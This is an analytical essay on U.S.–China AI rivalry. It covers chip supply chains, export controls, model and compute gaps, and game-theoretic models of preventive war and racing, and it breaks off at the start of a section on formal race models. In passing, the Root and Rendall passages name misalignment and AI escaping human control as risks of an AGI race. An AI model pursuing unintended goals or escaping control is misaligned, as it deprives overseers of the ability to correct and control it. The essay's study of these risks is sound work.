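# Would China tolerate a U.S. and allied race to human-level AI, and how could the rivalry escalate?

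## The claim, the two countries' positions and the chip supply

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and company heads describe their rivalry as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, meaning systems that match people across most cognitive tasks. The American effort depends on specialised chips, and nearly all of the best ones are made in Taiwan, an island that China claims. Some analysts conclude that the Chinese government would not tolerate the United States and its allies building AGI. If they are right, the rivalry could lead to sabotage, a blockade or a war between two nuclear powers.

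Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing holds that it is part of China and must one day unite with the mainland. China has so far relied on threats and coercion short of full-scale war, partly because American forces might come to Taiwan's defence.

### The claim in four premises

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, came close to stating the whole claim. They wrote that if Beijing feared the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage through AI, it would have a reason to speed up its efforts to take control of Taiwan and to cut off the chips. But they cautioned that politics would remain the main factor in what China does about Taiwan, and that it is debatable whether Xi Jinping, China's leader, thinks AGI is near.

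Four things have to hold for the claim to go through:

1. Beijing comes to expect that an American lead in AI would be decisive, and not merely expensive for China.
2. Beijing concludes that China cannot close the gap in time.
3. Beijing has some way to interfere that would really slow the Americans down.
4. Interfering looks better to Beijing than waiting.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the claim can be no likelier than its least likely premise. All the premises also concern the judgements of Chinese leaders, who could fear an American lead that is harmless or notice a decisive one too late.

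Each premise needs different evidence. The best guide to the first is what Chinese leaders write, say and fund. The second depends on how far behind Chinese models and chips are, and on how much Chinese firms can do with less computing power. The third raises practical questions about hacking, missiles and blockades, and about how quickly the United States could recover from them. The fourth requires the most evidence, covering the history of states that attacked a rival before it grew too strong, what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, and the nuclear weapons that both sides hold.

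"Interfere" is a broad term here. Someone could accept all four premises and expect China to use cyberattacks or a ban on mineral exports, but not to launch an amphibious invasion.

### What a decisive lead would be

The first premise rests on the worry that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could follow AGI quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the mechanism, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. AI systems take over part of the work of designing AI, and the resulting systems are better at that work, so the next generation arrives sooner and is better again. The same loop can run through hardware if AI helps design better chips and produce more of them. They write that the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already do a crucial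 share of the engineering.

Speed makes this a military question. If one country enters the loop a few months before another, its lead could grow from months of ordinary progress to something like decades. It might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that rivals could no longer resist it militarily.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive against any opponent. He argues that even a nuclear deterrent would not protect the loser, because better sensors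 could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable its forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

The Gulf War is a weaker analogy than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition's advantage came from equipment its soldiers already had. A country with superintelligence would start with designs that it still had to build. Rendall and colleagues report several scholars' doubts: new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, espionage could make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. None of this has been tested, so the disagreement is over how much physical bottlenecks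 would matter.

Not all advocates of an American lead think the race has a finish line, either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, treats the rivalry as a continuing contest that neither side wins for good. Anthropic still wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it believes frontier AI will shape the military balance. The company competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the policies it recommends. Its sincerity hardly matters for the first premise, though, because Chinese officials can read the paper and see a leading American lab asking for a lead large enough to set the terms.

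### How an AI chip comes to be

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to using more compute. Talent and data matter too, but a lab with too few chips cannot train the largest models or test many new ideas.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia is the largest designer, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Nvidia has no factory that could make its processors, so it sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates leading-edge chips (those made with the most advanced processes).

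TSMC builds each chip in layers on a disc of silicon, using lithography machines to print a pattern of extremely fine lines with light for every layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML also sells an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A factory without EUV can still make good chips, but it needs more steps for the same result and has to discard more of its output.

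AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that the processor doesn't sit waiting for data. South Korean firms make most HBM, and the American company Micron also supplies it. Joining the memory and processor in one unit, called advanced packaging, is a difficult step in itself, and TSMC does much of that in Taiwan as well. Server makers then build the finished units into racks, and data centre operators install thousands of these racks in halls with enough electricity and cooling.

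The United States designs the chips and buys most of them, but it needs allies both to make them and to keep them from China. If the Dutch government let ASML sell EUV machines to Chinese factories, or if South Korea put no limits on memory chip exports, American controls would be much less effective. The United States can restrict some sales by foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology. But Washington still depends on the cooperation of governments that have their own export industries to consider.

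Two dependences come out of this chain, and they run in different directions.

The United States depends on factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's most powerful processors. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, which began producing 4-nanometre chips in 2025 (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer). It has also promised more than $100 billion for further factories, packaging and research in the United States. But in August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote that chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. They thought it unlikely that the United States would achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Some analysts argue that this dependence invites an attack.

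China depends on foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes it as stuck at 7 nanometres because of American and allied controls on equipment. Memory may be the tighter limit. The research group Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main bottleneck for Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and does not expect Chinese memory production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030.

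In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued against dismissing China as a competitor. He wrote that "7nm is enough", since Nvidia had made a very good AI chip on that process, and that China would probably manufacture such chips at large scale within a few years. China does make 7nm chips, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, accounting for both the number of chips and the performance of each. So far, Aschenbrenner's forecast seems to have overestimated China's chip production, which gives some support to the second premise.

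### Export controls since 2022

Washington takes advantage of China's dependence through export controls, which are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Fear of a decisive advantage was part of the motive from early on, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials adopted the wider view that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever got there first dominate for good.

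The controls grew over the next two years. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licensing and controlled some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

U.S. policy on chip sales to China itself then changed several times. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American limits so that it could still sell in China. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume them to get China shipping vital supply-chain materials again. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, under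 certain conditions.

Bargaining was not the only reason for these reversals. Some of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was imminent, and if it is not, selling chips to China makes more sense than withholding them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

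The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the same history as one long tightening, with interruptions, and the newest rule is on its side. For years a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one, by using a data centre in another country over the internet. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026 and went after that practice. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gave the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. (The announcement has "super intelligence" chips where most people would write "AI chips"; the term there has nothing to do with superintelligence in the sense above.)

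According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a tiny number by the standards of frontier AI. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

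The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be passed on. American-owned buyers are exempt from these requirements. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

### The model gap and the compute gap in late 2026

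China's models are close behind the leading American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on an index that combines many tests. He then counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

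The lag depends on the date it is measured. It grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, and it was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time, and the lag to that date was about seven weeks.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares models across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference suggests that public tests may somewhat overstate how well open models perform.

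The larger uncertainty is how capable the labs' private models are. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. That applies in both countries, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed. Three months is a fair estimate of the gap between the two countries' publicly available models, but outsiders cannot measure the gap between their best internal models, which is the one that would matter in an intelligence explosion.

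China is behind in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the site's cooling units in satellite images, used the units' cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were installed. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equal to about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

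Their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the highest is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. They found two other sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed this one, and none far ahead of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

The comparison between the two sites does not measure each country's total compute. Huawei's output understates what Chinese labs can use, because they also run foreign chips, some imported and some rented abroad. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese labs, was still answering most of its users' requests on Western hardware. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions further, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.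 This forecast suits Anthropic's argument, but the ratio is of the same order of magnitude as the difference between the two sites.

Anthropic attributes China's ability to stay within three months on models, despite having much less compute, to talented researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of American ones. It expects the American advantage in compute to make a clear difference eventually, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments yield better methods, and AI systems that do research themselves need chips to run on. If that is right, the second premise of the claim will become truer as AI improves. Test scores do not yet show this. Raschka's figure of three months in December is about a month less than Epoch AI's average for the year, but the two use different indices and so small a difference means little.

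## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

A country that expects a rival to outgrow it may prefer to fight now, while it still has a fair chance. Analysts have explained wars this way since Thucydides, and the fourth premise of the claim, that Beijing would find interfering better than waiting, depends on it. Political scientists call such an attack preventive, because the attacker wants to stop its rival from becoming stronger later. (A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent.)

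But this doesn't explain why the rival, which is still fairly weak and would rather not be attacked, doesn't make concessions to keep the peace.

### Why the two sides don't make a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states go to war instead of negotiating a settlement. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement ends the war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it but would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. Each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, such as an even split. Fearon argued that older theories explained why war might attract a leader, but not why two leaders would fail to reach a deal that both would prefer.

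Bad information is one reason they miss it. Leaders know their own strength better than their rivals do, and they have an incentive to bluff, so rivals discount what they say. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them because the Russians had no reason to believe its announcements about the quality of its forces, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

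AI makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a secret cyberattack could leave a country weaker than its leaders know. Two governments could then enter the same crisis, each expecting to win.

Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. It can offer generous terms today, but both sides can foresee that once it is stronger it can demand better terms for itself, and that no court or police force will hold it to the old deal.

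In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had taken Kuwait and then Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. For Beijing, the equivalent would be an America that dictates terms on Taiwan and trade without fighting.

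### A toy model

A simplified version of Fearon's model makes the reasoning easier to check. The numbers are invented.

Two states dispute something worth 1 a year. Both value each year at 90% of the year before it, so owning the whole stake for good is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war settles ownership permanently. One of the states is about to decline: it would win a war today with probability 0.5, but from next year with probability only 0.1. War costs it c, in the same units as the stake. (In the AI case, China is the declining state, however fast its economy grows, because what counts is its expected position against an America with AGI.)

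If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c.

If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most the whole stake this year, worth 1. From next year, the rival will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 10 − c, or nothing if war would cost more than it brings in. So peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c) to the declining state.

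Fighting is the better choice whenever c is below 4. At c = 2, for example, fighting is worth 3 and peace only 1. A better deal does exist. If the declining state could be sure of 30% of the stake every year, that would also be worth 3 to it, and the rising state would keep 7 instead of the 5, minus its own costs, that it can expect from a war. But the rising state can't hand over more than 1 this year, and its promises about later years are worthless. (Fearon's own formula would put the limit at 31 with these numbers, because it would let the rising state demand more than the whole stake. The toy model doesn't allow that.)

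The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. A forty-point fall in the declining state's chance of winning leads to war if it takes one year, but not if it is spread evenly over eight. In the slower case, the chance falls by five points a year and still ends at 0.1. Fighting in the first year is still worth 5 − c, but waiting is now worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c, which is more. Waiting is also better in every later year, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for a small annual loss out of that year's stake.

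Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the stake minus what each side could secure by force. Suppose both states care about the future almost as much as the present, and war destroys a fixed share of the stake. A shift of forty percentage points in a state's chance of winning then leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 29% of the stake. Even a swing from certain victory to certain defeat would not lead to war if fighting destroyed more than half.

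Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips fit this description. If Washington sells them to China as a concession, China becomes stronger in the next round of bargaining, and if Washington withholds them, China becomes relatively weaker. Fearon had shown that such disputes need not end in war if power changes smoothly with each concession. War becomes a risk when a concession shifts power abruptly, as when it includes a mountain pass that makes whoever holds it much harder to beat. Powell added that the jump has to be large. If war would destroy 20% of the stake, only a jump of at least 25 points guarantees war.

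The case for a preventive attack therefore depends largely on an intelligence explosion, which would cause a large, sudden shift in the balance of power. If American labs instead stay a few months ahead year after year, the shift is gradual, and China has little reason to fight under the model, even though it is losing.

Powell also described a different route to war. A state that must spend heavily on arms indefinitely to protect its position may decide that fighting one war to remove the threat is cheaper. An open-ended AI race could create that pressure, but only if a war would end the race.

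### Doubt about the shift

Nobody in Beijing can know that AGI would shift power so far. Suppose the declining state thinks the shift will come next year with probability q, and otherwise never. With c at 2, fighting now is still worth 3. If the state waits, it gets 1 this year and nothing more if the shift comes. If the shift does not come, fighting would still be worth 3, so its rival has to offer it that much. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 3, which drops below 3 once q exceeds about 26%.

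The more a war would cost, the surer the state has to be:

| Cost of war (c) | Fighting pays if the chance of the shift is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 3.5 | 63% |
| 4 or more | no chance is high enough |

Two leaders with identical armies and identical interests could therefore make opposite choices. At c = 2, a leader who puts the chance of the shift at 10% waits, while one who puts it at 50% attacks. If Xi Jinping doubts that AGI is near, that alone could keep China from attacking.

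So better information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell's example is Britain before the Second World War. While British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they made concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, and they fought.

In *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a dilemma for government advisers. They would naturally tell leaders how powerful AI may become, but leaders who believe this are more likely to consider an attack. American officials and company heads face a similar problem when they talk about winning the race, because China's leaders hear this talk too.

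### What nuclear weapons change

So far c has been small, but for a war between the United States and China it would have to include the risk of nuclear escalation. Suppose that for the declining state c is 2 in a conventional war and 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the stake. A 2% chance of escalation would then raise the expected value of c to about 4. Above that level, the declining state would do better not to fight, even if the shift in power were certain.

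This is a strong reason to expect restraint, but it depends on leaders' estimates of the risk of escalation. Nuclear powers do sometimes fight each other. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted days. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this a rare instance of conventional conflict among nuclear powers. A government that believed it could keep the risk of escalation below 2% might still attack, especially by limited means such as sabotage.

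Nuclear weapons also reduce the shift in power itself. Fearon noted that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept its rival's new demands, it would keep its bargaining power and not need to attack now. A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, comes close to such a commitment. As long as China has one, the United States could not demand everything, even with AGI. Fearon's doubts that AI could take this capability away come from an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

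The toy model's most doubtful assumption, however, may lead it to understate the incentive to fight. It treats losing the stake as the worst thing that can happen in peace, but a government might expect a rival with superintelligence to overthrow it or destroy the country. Suppose the government values that outcome at −50, and that a war would stop the rival's AI programme whoever won. Peace is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 50 = −44, and fighting is better for the government as long as c is below 49. With the costs used above, a government certain that peace would end this way would accept an almost one-in-two chance of nuclear war to avoid it.

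Hardly anyone is that certain, but the example shows why fear for survival is much more dangerous than fear of losing a bargaining position. It also shows why it matters what China's leaders think an American government would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

### RAND's four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI would create this kind of pressure in practice. It is a political analysis that assumes rapid technical progress, and it finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The version from RAND, an American research organisation, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark quotes the four variables in its framework, and the toy model helps to show what each one does.

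RAND finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country to build it to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

The toy model overstates what an attack would achieve, because it assumes that war settles the matter for good. Destroying a data centre would not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, and the United States could rebuild. If an attack only postponed the shift by a year or two, Beijing would suffer most of the losses of a war and still end up in the position it had feared.

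The third variable is the cost of attacking. RAND suggests raising it with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would do more to make an attack ineffective than to make it expensive, but it would still discourage attackers.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. RAND includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, as well as armed conflict. A state that expects a stronger rival to treat it decently has little reason to go to war to prevent the rival's rise. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because British leaders did not expect the Americans to use their new strength against British vital interests. Few people in Beijing or Washington trust the other side that much.

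RAND describes conditions in which leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. They would have to believe that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without escalating to a general war that might destroy them anyway. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed opponent would find it hard to believe both.

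Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If American labs reach AGI first, as their current lead suggests, the United States would therefore be more likely than China to attack, with the aim of stopping China from catching up.

The toy model suggests why a country that already has AGI is more likely to attack than one that is behind. The country with AGI no longer has to guess what AGI can do, so its q is high. It would also be fighting at its strongest, and AGI might reduce the losses and expense of an attack. A country that is behind would have to strike a stronger opponent based on a forecast of what AGI can do. The claim that China would not tolerate an American race to AGI is about an attack by the country that is behind, which is the less likely case.

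*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also uses Fearon's theory but is less reassuring. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The disagreement may arise partly because Burdette and Demelash write about AGI, whereas the essay is about superintelligence, which would shift power much further.

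*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor led participants in discussing an AI crisis that threatened American security. Players who expected a first-mover advantage from AGI favoured more aggressive responses. The exercises are weak evidence about China, because they were about American decisions and people are more willing to use force when nobody gets hurt. But they do suggest that the link between beliefs and aggression isn't just an artefact of the mathematics.

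A further change to the toy model, adding the dangers of AGI itself, could favour peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a series of games about the race. The last adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, including misuse, the spread of the technology, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the toy model, the stake is a prize worth 10 to whoever holds it. If AGI might also ruin the winner, both sides have less to fight over and more reason to slow down together.

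### Preventive wars and cases of restraint

The theory has some historical support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The First World War is the best-known example. In 1914, German generals feared that Russia's military build-up, due for completion around 1917, would leave Germany unable to win a two-front war.

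But Taylor counted only wars. To judge how dangerous shifts in power are, one would also have to count the shifts that passed peacefully, such as the American rise past Britain. The wars he counted also all took place before nuclear weapons existed.

Attempts to stop nuclear programmes are a closer parallel, because they too concern a technology that could change the balance of power quickly. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not go to war to keep its monopoly, even though it knew the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. In 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. This counts somewhat against the idea that a state with an AGI monopoly would fight to preserve it, although attacking the Soviet Union would have meant another enormous war a few years after the last one.

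China's own bomb is an even better test. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, about stopping the Chinese programme, but he showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that an attack would probably only delay the programme. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb the next month.

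The American reasoning in 1964 matches RAND's framework closely. Officials expected a small shift in power, doubted that an attack would work, and thought it would have serious consequences. The Soviet Union faced a similar decision in 1969, during border fighting with China, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never carried out the strike, and China already had a few nuclear weapons by then.

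States have attacked nuclear programmes when the target could not hit back very hard. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, but according to Perry World House, as of November 2026 they had neither succeeded in destroying those facilities nor forced Tehran to negotiate the programme away. If two of the world's best air forces cannot reliably end a much weaker country's nuclear programme, China would have little reason to think it could end American AI development by force.

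No state is known to have started a preventive war against a rival that already had nuclear weapons. That record covers only about eight decades, and no rival in that time was close to building anything like superintelligence. It still makes a Chinese attack on the United States look unlikely, and the burden of proof should be on those who think AI would break the pattern.

### Would AI break the pattern?

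Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. In the toy model, this means q is close to zero. Such complacency lowers the risk of war, but they note that it may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. It could also end quickly if AI produced something that no government could dismiss.

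Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a rival's AI programme could be eliminated, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Data centres are easier to hit, but they belong to a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with one over an activity that looks harmless. Training a model breaks no treaty and poses no immediate threat. A Chinese leader who ordered a strike would have to explain to the Chinese public and the rest of the world why a data centre was worth a war.

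Against this, they point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They suggest that states might run a similar risk to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders will accept some risk of nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power, but it doesn't show that they will attack first. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and ended the crisis with a deal. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas an intelligence explosion would take place inside a company's computers, where the Chinese government might not be able to see it.

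Rendall and colleagues' most persuasive reason for worry is Taiwan. They think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. AI could contribute to a decision to fight even if it would not justify a war by itself. In the toy model, if taking Taiwan were worth an extra 1 to Beijing, fighting would be worthwhile up to losses of 5 instead of 4. A government that already had other reasons to fight could act on a much weaker belief about AGI than one considering a war over data centres alone.

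Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help states monitor arms control agreements and even make binding commitments, which would remove the underlying cause of the problem. But that help would arrive with AGI, and a Chinese attack to prevent an American monopoly would have to come before AGI.

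## Why each side speeds up when the other does

Washington and Beijing watch each other as they decide how fast to develop AI. This can create a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. One state takes a step to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and builds up in response, which leaves the first state less safe than before. This can happen even when neither state wants to attack anyone.

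Sarah Kreps, who wrote an essay in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because progress is hard to see when it sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies also do most of the work, on their own schedules. If a lab rushes out a model to beat a domestic competitor, the release may look from abroad like a move by its government.

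Miles Brundage, another contributor, is less pessimistic about measuring progress. Frontier AI still needs huge data centres, so governments can make informed estimates of a rival's computing power. These estimates are rough, though. Epoch AI's highest figure for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was four times its lowest. And as Brundage acknowledges, even a perfect count of chips would not show who controls them, what they are running or how good the algorithms are.

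Civilian and military uses also overlap. A model that finds security holes in a bank's software can also find them in an air-defence network. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, argue that checking how a country uses AI would mean prying into its military and economic secrets. The technology analyst Paul Triolo maintains in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, that the companies behind China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no link to its armed forces. Even if he is right, this can't reassure Washington much, because the Chinese army could adopt the same models later. Beijing has the same reason to worry about models from American labs.

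### Three versions of one game

A simple game shows how two sensible governments can end up racing. Each chooses either to race or to pace itself, which means developing AI no faster than safety testing allows. The payoffs are invented, and the American one comes first in each cell.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 3, 3 | −10, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −10 | −2, −2 |

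If Washington expects China to hold back, racing gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If it expects China to race, racing gives it −2 instead of −10. Racing is better either way, and the same holds for Beijing, so both race and get −2 when they could each have had 3. An agreement to hold back doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by breaking the agreement, whatever it expected the other to do.

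The gap between 5 and −10 is large because each side cares about its position relative to the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If governments think this way, any slowdown for safety is a loss unless the rival slows down too, and both do less safety work than would be best for them jointly.

If only the payoff for mutual racing changes, to a disastrous −12 for each side, the best reply to a racer is to hold back and accept −10, but the best reply to a country that holds back is still to race. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to convince the other that it won't stop. A government that has told its voters it must win no matter what has an advantage, as long as its rival hasn't done the same. If neither can convince the other, both may gamble. With these payoffs, each side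 races with 50% probability in equilibrium, so the disaster happens a quarter of the time.

If mutual racing is again worth −2 but racing alone brings only 1, perhaps because a rushed AGI would be dangerous to its owner, then a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, since neither country wants to hold back alone and get −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will.

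Early warning would let a country hold back with less certainty that its rival will do the same. If it could spot a racing rival soon enough to limit its own loss to −4, it would need to be only 50% sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing has the better payoff even if the rival is certain to hold back. People who disagree about whether a race is inevitable often disagree about the payoffs without saying so.

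### What the formal models add

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. Teams also have a level of enmity toward each other, and at the maximum, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

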